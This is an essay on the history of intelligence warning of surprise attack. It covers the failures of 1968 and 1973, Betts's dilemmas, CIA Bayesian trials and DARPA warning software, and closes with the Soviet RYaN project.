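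He also passed on an analyst's claim that a warning system the Defense Intelligence Agency developed later would almost certainly have produced a report by 19 August, because the invading forces were then at the highest readiness ever seen, above even the levels of May and July. The claim is plausible but easy to make in hindsight. A system with its threshold above the July level would have caught the invasion, but nobody knew in July where to set the threshold. With a lower one, the system would have issued a warning in May, and officials might have stopped listening by August. Another familiar sign, a Soviet military alert, was missing before the invasion, and later reviews questioned whether alerts were a good indicator of war.

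Within ten days, reports reached the White House that the Soviets might invade Romania, which had supported Dubček. President Lyndon Johnson warned Moscow publicly, and no invasion followed. It is not known whether the reports were wrong or his warning deterred the Soviets.

### The Middle East, 1973

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and the two armies now faced each other across the Suez Canal. Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not start a war until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, later called this "the conception". It had a reasonable basis, since Egypt had lost most of its air force on the ground in a single morning in 1967. In effect, the Israelis had picked one of Patton's necessary steps and were reassured because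 Egypt had not taken it. But President Anwar Sadat of Egypt decided on a smaller war, in which his army would cross the canal and hold a strip of land protected by anti-aircraft missiles. He didn't need to strike Israel's air bases to do that.

In the spring of 1973, Egyptian preparations suggested that an attack was coming. Israel's intelligence chief thought it unlikely, but David Elazar, the military chief of staff, took the danger seriously. Israel raised its readiness at a cost of millions of dollars, and no attack came. The political scientist Richard Betts described the effect on Elazar in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), which became the best-known study of why warning fails. Betts, citing information from Michael Handel, a scholar of the war, wrote that the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. Elazar complained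 that because he had been wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he failed to sway his colleagues when he was right.

Egypt announced manoeuvres for the first week of October 1973. Its troops had exercised beside the canal many times before, and it had repeatedly called up and released reservists that year. Syria was massing forces opposite the Golan Heights. The Israelis thought Syria feared an Israeli strike, because Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft on 13 September. Then Soviet families began to leave both countries in a hurry, which was hard to explain by either an Egyptian exercise or Syrian fear of an attack. Israel put its regular forces on high alert on 5 October but did not call up its reserves, which made up most of its army. Early the next morning, a well-placed Egyptian source warned that war would begin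 around sunset. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, before most of the reservists could reach the front.

American analysts had much of the same evidence, but they also saw that the Israelis, who knew the region better and had more to lose, seemed calm. Betts cited the draft report of a congressional inquiry, which found that the Americans had disregarded warning indicators because these contradicted finished reports playing down the chance of war. On the morning the war began, the Watch Committee could still find no hard evidence of a coordinated offensive. According to *National Intelligence Warning*, an article by an NSA manager, the official verdict afterwards was that collectors had found the indications and reported them properly, but nobody had turned them into a clear warning to national leaders.

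The United States responded with a new kind of document, the Alert Memorandum. The director of central intelligence proposed it in August 1974 and noted that it would need no new staff or money. It would be a short, explicit warning in the name of all the agencies, sent to the most senior officials as early as possible. It would set out the facts, what they might lead to, how well the agencies could follow events, and any dissent. This dealt with one failing that Grabo had complained of since Korea, the ominous phrase buried deep in a long report. It was less help with the failure of October 1973, because analysts who believed that Egypt was only on manoeuvres would have had no reason to write one.

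The agencies issued 24 memoranda in the first two years, then none between August 1976 and November 1978. They resumed after a House committee criticized the state of warning work. The director also created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning and gave it to Lehman, who had written the Cuban post-mortem. The NSA article called many of the later memoranda "remarkably accurate" but gave no count of the warnings that came true.

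### Exercises, explanations and false alarms

A sign's diagnostic value depends on what else the analyst thinks might be going on. An army on manoeuvres has to move troops, stock fuel and use its radios heavily, so an analyst who believes in the manoeuvres expects all of these signs, and ten reports of troop movements raise hardly more suspicion than one. Adding up the reports on a list as though each were separate evidence would miss this. The useful reports are those that the innocent explanation can't easily cover. In 1968 these included troops who stayed in place after their exercise had ended, and in 1973 they included the departure of the Soviet families.

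An attacker whose build-up is too large to hide can claim that the troops are on manoeuvres, which is probably the oldest cover story in warfare. Western analysts had long expected Moscow to try it, yet many still half believed it in 1968. Grabo insisted that there were no genuine exercises that July and August, only mobilisation for the invasion. The Soviet Union and its allies had for years regularly announced exercises that then took place, and she thought this had taught analysts to trust the announcements. Some studies written after the invasion still referred to the "exercises" as if they had happened.

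A state can get this effect without planning it. The Soviets may have held their earlier exercises simply to train their troops. Grabo helped write a post-mortem on Czechoslovakia in which analysts from several agencies disagreed about whether Moscow had tried to deceive them. She thought it had tried, but that the Americans had mostly deceived themselves.

Grabo relied for her account of deception on Barton Whaley, who had collected cases of surprise from twentieth-century wars. Whaley concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, however experienced the victim, and that a few simple tricks work repeatedly. In the cases where an attacker achieved surprise, the victim was wrong about the place in 72 per cent, the time in 66 per cent and the form of the attack in only 25 per cent. Grabo counted the missiles in Cuba among the famous examples of surprise about form. The success rate may be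 too high because, as Grabo noted, much of what is known about deception comes from the memoirs of people who took part, and people are probably keener to write about the tricks that worked.

False alarms are the third difficulty, and some of them come from accurate reports. Between November 1939 and May 1940 Colonel Hans Oster, a senior German counter-intelligence officer, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking in the west. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May, but the Dutch did not alert their forces. He had been right about the plans each time, but he seemed always wrong to the Dutch because Hitler kept postponing the attack. The Belgians had received many similar warnings and did go on alert, so repeated alarms don't always have this effect.

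In other cases the earlier reports may have been worthless. For at least a year before June 1950, American analysts had received about one report a month naming a date for a North Korean attack. They had no good reason to believe the June report more than the others. Grabo suspected that North Korean or Soviet intelligence had planted some of these reports.

False alarms also cost money and damage reputations, as Elazar found. Egypt had a large standing army and could mobilise and stand down repeatedly, whereas Israel had to take civilians out of their jobs each time it responded in full. An attacker with that advantage can wear down a defender by mobilising repeatedly, even if it never lies.

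### Betts's argument and the replies to it

Betts argued in his article that intelligence failures are inevitable and that better organization cannot prevent them. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous, the people judging it are ambivalent, and reforms adopted after a disaster decay when the danger seems to have passed. He also thought that the worst failures came more from the psychology of leaders, who often heard a correct estimate and dismissed it, than from analysts who missed the relevant facts.

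Betts argued that most of the faults behind these failures were dilemmas, in which the cure for one failure helps to cause the next. Many reformers had treated each failure as a fault to repair. In October 1973 the Americans trusted finished analysis over raw reports. A Senate committee found that in the Cyprus crisis of 1974 officials had focused on the latest raw reports and neglected the analysis. Any rule favoring either analysis or raw reports would have made one of these failures worse.

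Betts applied the same reasoning to the popular remedies. If analysts always assume the worst, a government will spend heavily on alerts and soon tire of them. An official devil's advocate becomes easy to ignore because everyone knows that the job is to argue against the prevailing view. Giving rival views an equal hearing strengthens wrong arguments along with right ones, and leaves a busy leader to choose between experts. Even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, a post he held briefly, Betts never had time to read all the intelligence that bore on his work.

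His best evidence came from Israel, where reforms proposed after the war included an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and more independence for civilian intelligence. The United States already had an equivalent of each and had failed in 1973 too. Israel was surprised again on 7 October 2023. The Alert Memorandum was out of use when his article appeared, which also fits his argument about decay.

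Betts also repeated a joke about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Each year worried colleagues predicted war, and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. His forecasts were right in almost every year, but they were useless as warning because they missed both world wars.

Betts's evidence consists mostly of failures, which weakens his argument. Grabo described a success in the Middle East. American intelligence reported before June 1967 that Israel was ready to launch a successful surprise attack on Egypt with little or no warning, and Israel did so on 5 June. Betts accepted that successes are hard to identify, but if they are, the rate of failure is unknown. Some failures may be inevitable even if good practice can make failure much rarer.

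His emphasis on leaders also fits some cases better than others. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) takes from Betts the idea that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. That was true of Czechoslovakia and of October 1973, but barely true of the Soviet Union in the spring of 1962. Grabo also struggled to identify any neglected evidence before East Germany closed the border inside Berlin in August 1961. The available reports pointed to a different, milder measure. When evidence is missing, governments can buy more aircraft and satellites to look for it, and the photographs of October 1962 show that this sometimes works.

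Others have tried to improve the analysis. Jack Davis, who taught CIA analysts from cases of past success and failure, recommended structured methods that make analysts set out their assumptions and test alternatives. In the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* he describes these methods as insurance against relying on private judgement, unstructured debate and the opinion of one's boss. Betts could accept that modest claim. Jeffrey Cooper went further in a monograph on repairing intelligence analysis, treating many failures as the product of bad working habits that agencies could correct. The monograph lacks the detailed case studies of failures and successes needed to settle the matter, an omission regretted in its own foreword.

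Under Grabo's simpler rule, analysts should usually give more weight to current indications when they conflict with a standing estimate of what an adversary is likely to do. The rule would have helped in Cuba in September 1962, over Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and in Israel in October 1973. It would also have supported the alarms over Romania in 1968 and Israel in May 1973, when no attack came. Accepting more such false alarms may well be the right choice, but it doesn't resolve Betts's dilemma.

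A government can also prepare to limit its losses when warning fails. Betts later urged policymakers to accept that intelligence will occasionally fail disastrously, according to a CIA review of his 2007 book, *Enemies of Intelligence*. The Soviet Union took a similar lesson from 1967, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground. It had been helping Egypt with intelligence and seemed as surprised as the Egyptians. Grabo wrote that the Soviets began building individual shelters for their own aircraft soon afterwards.

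## Attempts to turn the lists into numbers (1963–1983)

Patton doubted in 1959 that anyone could usefully add up weighted reports, but over the next 25 years analysts and computer scientists tried. They wanted to know how much weight to give each sign, and how high the total had to be to justify an alarm.

### Scoring the signs, 1963

By the early 1960s the National Indications Center had a revised list of 123 indicators. It used the list mainly to watch for a premeditated surprise attack on the United States, and nobody had agreed on what else the Soviet bloc might do. Ramsey and Boerner set out to define the alternatives as carefully as the center had defined the signs. Their experiment, which appeared in the CIA's classified journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 1963, began with seven hypotheses:

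- premeditated surprise attack
- pre-emptive attack
- escalation from limited to general war
- limited war
- guerrilla warfare
- a diplomatic crisis with no military intent
- military suppression of an internal conflict

Ramsey and Boerner picked 28 of the 123 indicators and asked five people experienced in warning to score each one for each hypothesis, from −2 (strong evidence against) to +2 (strong evidence in favour). Each judge worked alone and made 196 judgements. The five agreed closely on many indicators, although some avoided the extreme scores. They hardly agreed on others, so Ramsey and Boerner asked them to write down their reasons. Some disagreements were fundamental. Others arose because the judges had understood the hypotheses differently. After the judges settled the definitions and scored again, much of the discrepancy disappeared.

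This persuaded the two researchers to describe hostile actions in more detail, specifying the degree of surprise, the area attacked, the attacker, the forces, the weapons, the targets and any accompanying diplomacy. They classified Pearl Harbor as a premeditated surprise attack by Japan on American possessions and bases, using air and naval forces and high explosives, after negotiations in Washington. The scheme could generate several hundred thousand hypotheses, but they thought fewer than fifty were plausible. It still needed an "other" entry under every heading, and they gave the example of the Berlin Wall, which would have to go under "other" weapons.

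For the statistical analysis they kept the seven original hypotheses but only eight indicators. They averaged the judges' scores, which gave each hypothesis a profile of eight numbers. To draw the profiles on a flat page, they used a technique called canonical variates, which replaces the original scales with new ones, each a weighted mixture of all the old ones. A few of the new scales usually capture most of the differences between profiles. They did the arithmetic on an IBM 709 computer. Two of the new scales held 76 per cent of the information in the profiles (52 and 24 per cent). That is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because seven profiles never need more than six scales, and the largest two of six must hold at least a third of the information.

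On the resulting map, limited war, guerrilla warfare and the suppression of internal conflicts formed a cluster, with the diplomatic crisis nearby. The main axis separated this cluster from premeditated and pre-emptive attack, with escalation about midway between them. Three signs pulled a hypothesis most strongly towards the general-war side: expanded submarine operations, new code or transmission systems, and a sudden softening of propaganda. The other axis separated escalation from pre-emption. Moving bombers and tankers to forward bases favoured escalation, which the researchers attributed to the high chance that such a move would be detected. Premeditated attack lay further from pre-emption than they had expected, perhaps because the judges were unsure how much deception to expect.

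Anthony Quibble, a reader, found a flaw in these explanations in a letter that the journal printed under the title *Study in Indications Methodology*. Ramsey and Boerner had used a maintenance stand-down in the Soviet tactical air force to explain the position of the limited-war cluster, but the judges had scored a stand-down as evidence against all three hypotheses in the cluster. Ramsey and Boerner conceded the point and identified two more explanations that contradicted the scores. They still maintained that patterns of scores could distinguish the hypotheses, and the map did not depend on their explanations. But they had found the map reassuring partly because it matched their intuitions, and some of those intuitions turned out to contradict the scores.

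Nobody compared the judges' scores with what armies had done before past attacks, so the map shows only that five specialists expected limited and general war to look different. All five could have been wrong in the same way. Ramsey and Boerner noted that the judges had considered each sign in isolation, with no stated international background, and that the scores did not account for how likely a sign was to occur or to be detected. They wanted to repeat the analysis with all 123 indicators.

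### How far a sign should move the odds

A score of +2 records that a judge thinks a sign counts strongly in favour of war. It doesn't specify how far an analyst who sees the sign should raise the chance of war. Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, can answer that question. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's first trials of the rule, explained it to his colleagues in *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967). In terms of odds it is a single multiplication:

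R = P × L

P is the odds of the event before the analyst sees the sign, and R is the revised odds afterwards. L, the likelihood ratio, measures the sign's diagnostic value. It is the chance of seeing the sign if the event is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event is not coming. A sign with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, however alarming it looks, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence against the event.

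Zlotnick illustrated this with two boxes of poker chips, one 60 per cent red and 40 per cent blue, the other with the opposite mix. A gambler who doesn't know which box he has starts with even odds. He draws one chip at a time, putting each back before drawing again. A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 3 to 2, in favour of the mostly red box, and a blue chip moves the odds back by the same factor. After 12 red and 8 blue draws, he has drawn four more reds than blues, so the odds are slightly better than 5 to 1 that he has the mostly red box.

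The same method applies to a possible war. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99, and an analyst then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely before a war as otherwise. Multiplying the odds by three five times gives 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71 per cent. One such sign would have raised the probability only to about 3 per cent.

Psychologists at the University of Michigan had found that people are poor at combining evidence in their heads. In one experiment, students read a series of events and judged how much more likely each would be before various wars than in peace. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically gave 2 to 1. When the ratios implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they gave about 6 to 1. Supporters of the Bayesian method concluded that people should judge the individual signs and let a machine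 multiply the ratios. Students were similarly cautious in the poker-chip experiments, where caution was plainly a mistake. It is less clearly a mistake in intelligence work, because a second report often repeats what the first one revealed.

### Signs with a common cause

The figure of 71 per cent assumes that the five signs are independent, meaning that, whether or not war is coming, seeing one does not make the others more likely. An army exercise breaks this assumption because it produces many of the listed signs at once. Suppose all five signs come from one exercise, and an exercise is three times as likely before a war as at other times. The five signs then count as one, the odds of war rise only to 3 to 99, and the chance of war is about 3 per cent. Two analysts with identical reports can therefore reach 3 per cent and 71 per cent if one counts the exercise as a single sign and the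 other counts it as five.

Most real cases fall in between, since an army preparing to attack may do slightly more than an army on exercise. If the first sign triples the odds and each of the other four raises them by only a fifth, the probability of attack is about 6 per cent.

The CIA's working rule was to combine items if appraising them separately would double-count evidence. A series of photographs of one missile site under construction counted as a single piece of evidence, and so did repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme. Zlotnick also insisted on counting events rather than reports, since a minor event can generate many reports and an important one very few. But analysts still had to decide where one event ended and another began.

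A subtler form of dependence arises when "no attack" covers several different situations. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper he gave in 1970, Zlotnick described a large power that threatens a small neighbour and eventually invades. If it does not invade, it may still be trying to frighten the neighbour, or it may be doing nothing unusual. Suppose, using invented figures, that troops have a 90 per cent chance of moving to the border before an invasion, an 80 per cent chance if the power only wants to frighten its neighbour, and a 5 per cent chance if it wants neither.

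In calm times the analyst might think that, if no invasion is coming, the chance of intimidation is 10 per cent. The chance of troop movements without an invasion is then 12.5 per cent, and the movements have a likelihood ratio of about 7. After weeks of threats, the analyst may raise the chance of intimidation to 95 per cent. The same movements are then 76 per cent likely without an invasion, and their ratio falls to about 1.2. Evidence can therefore lose most of its value just as a crisis nears its peak. American analysts were in this position over Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968.

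### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Analysts also need the base rate, which is how often attacks happen. Suppose a country suffers an attack in one week out of 500, or about once every ten years. Its warning system flags 90 per cent of the weeks with an attack and 5 per cent of the quiet ones. In 10,000 weeks there will be 20 attacks, and the system will flag 18 of them. It will also flag 499 of the 9,980 quiet weeks. Only 18 of the 517 alarms, or about 3.5 per cent, will be real.

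The chance of an alarm before an attack is different from the chance of an attack after an alarm. People who hear that a system catches 90 per cent of attacks may confuse the two and assume that an alarm means a 90 per cent chance of attack. The system in the example is rather good, since an alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 18. But the odds start at 1 to 499, so even after an alarm they are only about 1 to 28.

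Officials can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, so that the system needs more evidence before it flags a week, but it will then miss more attacks, as the table shows. The table assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in both quiet weeks and attack weeks, with the same width but a higher average in attack weeks. The second row is the example above.

| Share of quiet weeks flagged | Share of attack weeks flagged | Attacks missed, out of 20 | False alarms in 10,000 weeks | Share of alarms that are real |
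|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | Fewer than 1 | 1,996 | 1% |
| 5% | 90% | 2 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 7 | 50 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 11 | 10 | 47% |

Once nearly half of the alarms are real, the system misses more than half of the attacks. The government can reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time only by getting better evidence.

The right threshold for an alarm depends on the response it triggers. Acting on a 3.5 per cent chance of attack is worthwhile if being prepared would save at least 29 times the cost of the response. Extra reconnaissance flights could easily meet that test, but calling up the reserves might not, especially since repeated alarms can make people less willing to respond. If the flights also provided an independent check with the same error rates as the original system, a second alarm would raise the probability of an attack from 3.5 to about 39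 per cent.

All of this assumes that somebody knows the error rates. But nobody could tell from the dozen or so crises Grabo thought worth studying whether a system would catch 90 per cent of attacks or 60 per cent.

### The CIA's trials

In the summer of 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence reanalyzed the Cuban missile crisis, using Bayes's rule to estimate the odds that Moscow would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba. Before 1962, agents and refugees had reported missiles in Cuba more than 200 times, and aerial photography had confirmed none of the reports. The analysts therefore set the odds in January 1962 at 10 to 1 against a shipment. They then worked through the year's evidence, giving each item a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating between 0 and 1. They raised the ratio to the power of the rating, so an item rated 0 left the odds unchanged.

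Zlotnick published two of the items. Signs of friction between Cuba and Moscow had a ratio of 1 to 1.2, slightly against the missiles, and a reliability of 0.8. Cuban hints that something would change in September had a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in favour and a reliability of 0.5. Together the two raised the odds of missiles by about 6 per cent. With all the evidence, the odds in mid-September were still 3 to 1 against, which fitted the agencies' published estimate that such a deployment was unlikely. By the end of the first week of October, the odds were even. The U-2 photographed the missiles on 14 October.

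This would have been a useful warning in 1962, but the analysts of 1967 already knew the outcome, which may have affected their ratios even if they tried to be fair. The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. If the analysts had begun at 100 to 1 against, the same evidence would have left them at 10 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick saw that the starting odds would matter this much whenever analysts had few separate pieces of evidence, as they usually would. He suggested that they might do better to report how far the odds had moved. A tenfold rise since January would have deserved attention from any starting point. He also proposed repeating the calculation with different ratios to see which judgements the answer depended on.

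The replay exposed other difficulties. An analyst who thinks Moscow would never send missiles to Cuba will distrust a refugee who claims to have seen one, and the low reliability rating then puts the analyst's existing opinion back into the calculation. In his later paper, Zlotnick pointed out that President Kennedy's public warnings against missiles in Cuba could mislead someone who applied the rule mechanically. Kennedy was more likely to issue the warnings if missiles were on the way, so the rule would raise the odds of missiles, even though Kennedy hoped the warnings would keep them out. Evidence also loses value over time. A Soviet assurance about Cuba in the summer of 1962 was worth less a month later, because Moscow could have changed its mind.

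The CIA tried the method on a live problem in 1969, after fighting on the Soviet–Chinese border. That August, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Charles Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes the trial. Six senior analysts from six offices first estimated the chance of a Soviet attack in September, and their estimates ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Each week they gave a new estimate in the ordinary way and listed the events that had influenced them. Their lists were merged into one, without duplicates. For each event on the merged list, every analyst estimated how likely it was if an attack was coming and how likely if it was not. Bayes's rule then produced a second estimate for each analyst.

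No attack came, so lower estimates were closer to the truth. For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimate had always been lower than the ordinary one. The exception was Analyst B, who had started at 85 per cent. His Bayesian estimates stayed above his own revised ones. These results are weak evidence for the method, because when nothing happens, any procedure that lowers the estimates will look better, even simply halving them. Fisk acknowledged that the trial did not establish the Bayesian method as a better way to forecast.

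He valued it more as a record of how each analyst weighed the evidence. Before the trial, analysts had accused one another of ignoring important facts, and nobody could check because no such record existed. During the trial they could see exactly where they differed. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Beijing in September, Analyst B treated the visit as irrelevant, while Analyst E took it as a powerful sign that there would be no war. The two could then argue about that specific difference, although the figures could not show who was right.

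The agency then used the method in regular reports. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976), by Nicholas Schweitzer of its Office of Political Research, describes three series. The first covered a possible North Vietnamese offensive in the dry season of 1974. The second, which began that summer, covered possible war between the Soviet Union and China. The third ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976 and covered possible war between Israel and its neighbours. For this last series, analysts chose among four hypotheses for the next 30 days: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack, an Israeli attack, or an Egyptian decision to abandon the disengagement agreement with Israel.

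On the first day of each round, analysts sent in the items they thought relevant, and a coordinator circulated the combined list without names. The next day each analyst returned probabilities for the items. One of Schweitzer's examples was a remark by Israel's finance minister that the economy was one of "war and scarcity". An analyst might think there was a 99 per cent chance of hearing this if Israel was planning to attack Syria, and 80 per cent if it was not. The remark would raise the probability of an Israeli attack from 10 to 12 per cent. Ten independent remarks of equal weight would raise it to about 48 per cent. But if ministers were all repeating one agreed message, the probability should stay at 12 per cent. Schweitzer therefore asked analysts to rate only one of any items that overlapped.

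The reports correctly predicted that there would be no war, and by Schweitzer's account the calculations moved towards that answer before the analysts' own judgement did. But none of the feared events happened while the analysts were watching for them. North Vietnam's final offensive came in 1975, the year after the Vietnam series. Schweitzer recognized that nobody could judge how well the method predicted war until one of the feared events happened. Zlotnick had foreseen this problem in his 1970 paper. Situations usually change little from one week to the next, so researchers would need a great many live trials to collect even a few real surprises.

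The method also had practical drawbacks. Reports were at least three days old when they reached readers, which made them too slow for a crisis. The 30-day window kept moving, so the office had to drop old evidence and recalculate. In the early rounds, when readers could see which line on the chart belonged to which analyst, a few analysts adjusted their probabilities to get the result they wanted. The office made the Bayesian lines anonymous and added a separate chart where analysts could put their names to their hunches.

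The probabilities of the four hypotheses also had to add up to 100 per cent, which left no room for any other possibility. Schweitzer knew this was unrealistic and quoted the Prussian field marshal Moltke, who said that the enemy always has three courses open and usually takes the fourth. Bayes's rule can only divide probability among the hypotheses it is given. If analysts give one of them a probability of zero, no later evidence can raise it.

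Schweitzer contrasted these political questions with identifying military units in photographs, a task that suited the rule very well. Ten tanks might have a 90 per cent chance of appearing with a motorized rifle battalion and a 10 per cent chance with an infantry unit. Analysts first guessed these figures and later supplemented their guesses with a study of known units. Analysts estimating the chance of war had no comparable set of known cases.

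### Percentages for policymakers

Readers liked Schweitzer's charts, but he suspected that much of the reports' success came from their brevity rather than the method. In 1975 the CIA issued a handbook on Bayesian analysis, but many officials just wanted a number in place of words such as "possibly". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces how the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, tried to give them one. The agency's director, Samuel Wilson, thought that if weather forecasters could give percentages, so could his analysts.

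In January 1976 the agency began adding percentages to some of its reports, along with letters from A to C to show the analyst's confidence in the sources. It asked 750 readers for their opinion, and most of the 128 who answered liked the percentages but had little enthusiasm for the letters. That July the agency adopted percentages for all the major judgements in one of its main series and dropped the letters. The practice lasted at least until August 1977, and probably continued in some form for about two more years.

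Marchio thought the departure of its sponsors was one of the main reasons it ended. The deputy secretary of defence who had pressed for it left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. Interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, published in April 1977, showed little dissatisfaction with the traditional words, and none of the interviewees cited the numerical experiments as a model. Analysts worried that percentages would make a hunch look like a measurement. One CIA officer took a course in the new methods but found no support for them when he returned to his office.

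The agency also failed to track consistently how accurate its judgements were. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, and so can learn whether rain follows a 70 per cent forecast about seven times in ten. Warning analysts rarely get such feedback. Unless they record the few outcomes they do see, neither they nor their readers can tell whether "70 per cent" means anything more precise than "probably".

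### Warning by computer

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, wanted a computer to monitor the whole world for the pattern of events that precedes a crisis. After basic research in the social sciences from 1974 to 1976, its contractors built the Early Warning and Monitoring System, which Davies and Bell (1978) explained in the *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System*. The first demonstration version covered nine countries and four past crises. By 1977 the system covered every country, with data going back to 1966.

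An analyst dialled in from a terminal over a telephone line and chose a country, a pair of countries or a region. The computer could then plot the countries' political actions towards each other, retrieve descriptions of the events, and estimate the probability of a crisis month by month. With data on enough past events, researchers could in principle measure what was normal between two countries and how often a change had preceded trouble, instead of asking experts to guess.

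But the system recorded political actions, not the movements of troops and fuel that filled the military lists. Its developers were still exploring how to combine it with the military indicator systems, and they planned to add economic and domestic data. They consulted the Defense Intelligence Agency's alert centre and revised the software to suit users, but in November 1978 Davies and Bell still counted the handover to users among the problems to be solved. The political scientists Schrodt and Gerner later described early-warning research as "moribund for about a decade" after the work of the late 1970s.

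DARPA also paid for a study of how computers might help the analysts themselves. Clarkson, Krasno and Kidd (1980), in *Indications and Warning Analysis Management System (IWAMS)*, drew on about two months of observation at military warning centres. They found that very little working time had ever gone into projecting where events might lead, and thought no satisfactory method for doing so existed. They also worried that people forget how a situation looked before they learned the outcome, which makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Their design would store each step of an analyst's reasoning so it could be checked later. It would also measure how much material was waiting and how much of it the analyst had interpreted. They did not expect any machine to replace the analyst.

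Clarkson then worked on an expert system, a program that applies rules of thumb collected from specialists, to do some of the reasoning. Lenat, Clarkson and Kiremidjian presented it in *An Expert System for Indications & Warning Analysis* at the 1983 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Warning seemed a good subject because analysts already described their reasoning in rules of thumb, and because American defence analysts changed jobs so often that expertise was frequently missing where it was needed.

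The program had 60 rules and worked at three levels: individual reports, indicators, and general states such as full military readiness. After a report that a barracks was suddenly empty, one rule predicted that a report of troops moving by road or rail to a nearby staging area would follow within a day. Other rules worked backwards, so a report of troops on a train implied that a barracks had emptied a few days earlier. Another rule activated the indicator for assembling ground forces if, within four days, there were at least six reports of troops preparing to leave their bases. At least five of these had to be real reports rather than the program's own predictions, and at least four had to involve more than 500 troops with air defences. The indicator for civilian preparations also had to be active already.

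The designers didn't know exactly how much evidence each rule should require, so they gave every rule a strict and a lenient version and ran the program both ways. If both runs reached the same broad conclusion at about the same time, the analyst could trust it more. If they differed on something important, the program traced the difference to particular facts and listed them for collectors to check. Running the program both ways resembled Zlotnick's proposal to repeat the calculation with different ratios. An analyst could also click on any conclusion to see the rules and reports behind it, which partly met the need for accounts that Fisk had identified.

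The program had no base rate, however, and its rule for ground forces counted reports. A large exercise could produce six reports of troops leaving their bases as easily as preparations for war could, and the rule would treat both the same way. The program's designers demonstrated it on two invented countries, Upper X and Lower X, so the demonstration could not show how often it would have been right about real ones. They called it "little more than a prototype" and used it mainly to collect analysts' suggestions for the next version. They also planned a program that would generate long chains of events ending in disaster and identify the information that would reveal each chain early. This second program might have found dangers that no analyst had thought to list, but it would have had to build its chains from the same facts and rules.

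## The Soviet list for a nuclear attack that was not coming (1981–1991)

The Soviet Union also kept a list of warning signs. In 1981 the KGB, its security and foreign intelligence service, launched RYaN, a project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies. The name came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The West was not preparing such an attack, so any signs KGB officers found had another explanation.

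### Why the KGB began to look

The Soviet leaders of the early 1980s remembered June 1941, when Germany invaded and caught the Red Army unprepared. They feared that new American missiles would make a surprise attack possible again. They worried most urgently about the Pershing II, which the Americans planned to base in West Germany from late 1983. It would arrive so quickly that it might destroy the Soviet command before anyone could order a reply.

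*Forecasting Nuclear War*, a dossier by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, traces the project to 1979, when a KGB research institute began studying how to get early warning of a first strike, a nuclear attack that opens a war. In May 1981 KGB chairman Yuri Andropov and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told a closed conference of KGB managers that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war.

Andropov was less certain in private. That July he told Erich Mielke, East Germany's minister for state security, that the Americans "are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them". He thought they wanted enough military superiority to get their way without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. So RYaN may have begun partly as a precaution against an attack that Andropov, its sponsor, thought unlikely.

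### Who reported to whom

In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London station seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to locate evacuation shelters, find out how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the people who would take part in a nuclear decision. The tasks also covered the heads of churches and banks.

Headquarters was less organized than these instructions suggest. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, discussed RYaN with the Stasi, the East German security ministry. According to the Stasi's *About the Talks with Comrade V. A. Kryuchkov* (1983), he said nobody had yet made the central decisions. His staff had filled seven binders with ideas and knew of "thousands of characteristics" that might precede a war, but had not settled where to put the assessment centre. A few stations, including Bonn, were reporting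 every two weeks, although Kryuchkov observed that a country could now use its strategic nuclear weapons at less than 24 hours' notice.

The KGB built a proper organization for RYaN the following summer. Markus Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, recorded what Kryuchkov's deputy, Lev Shapkin, told the East Germans that August. The KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYaN, 50 of them for a new division created in July. About 15 people would keep watch around the clock, while others updated the indicators, followed world events and coordinated the work. The division's head was also secretary of a commission under Viktor Chebrikov, by then the KGB's chairman. Selected stations abroad sent reports directly to Kryuchkov every month, and immediately when urgent, with a copy to the department that ran the station.

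The East Germans mattered because they had agents throughout West Germany and inside NATO headquarters. In February 1985 Mielke made early warning of a nuclear attack the absolute priority for his whole ministry. Wolf, who ran its foreign intelligence service, had to write a catalogue of indicators on the KGB's model and set up a situation centre with its own link to Moscow. The centre took more than a year to organize. In his memoirs Wolf called these war games "a burdensome waste of time", but he followed orders.

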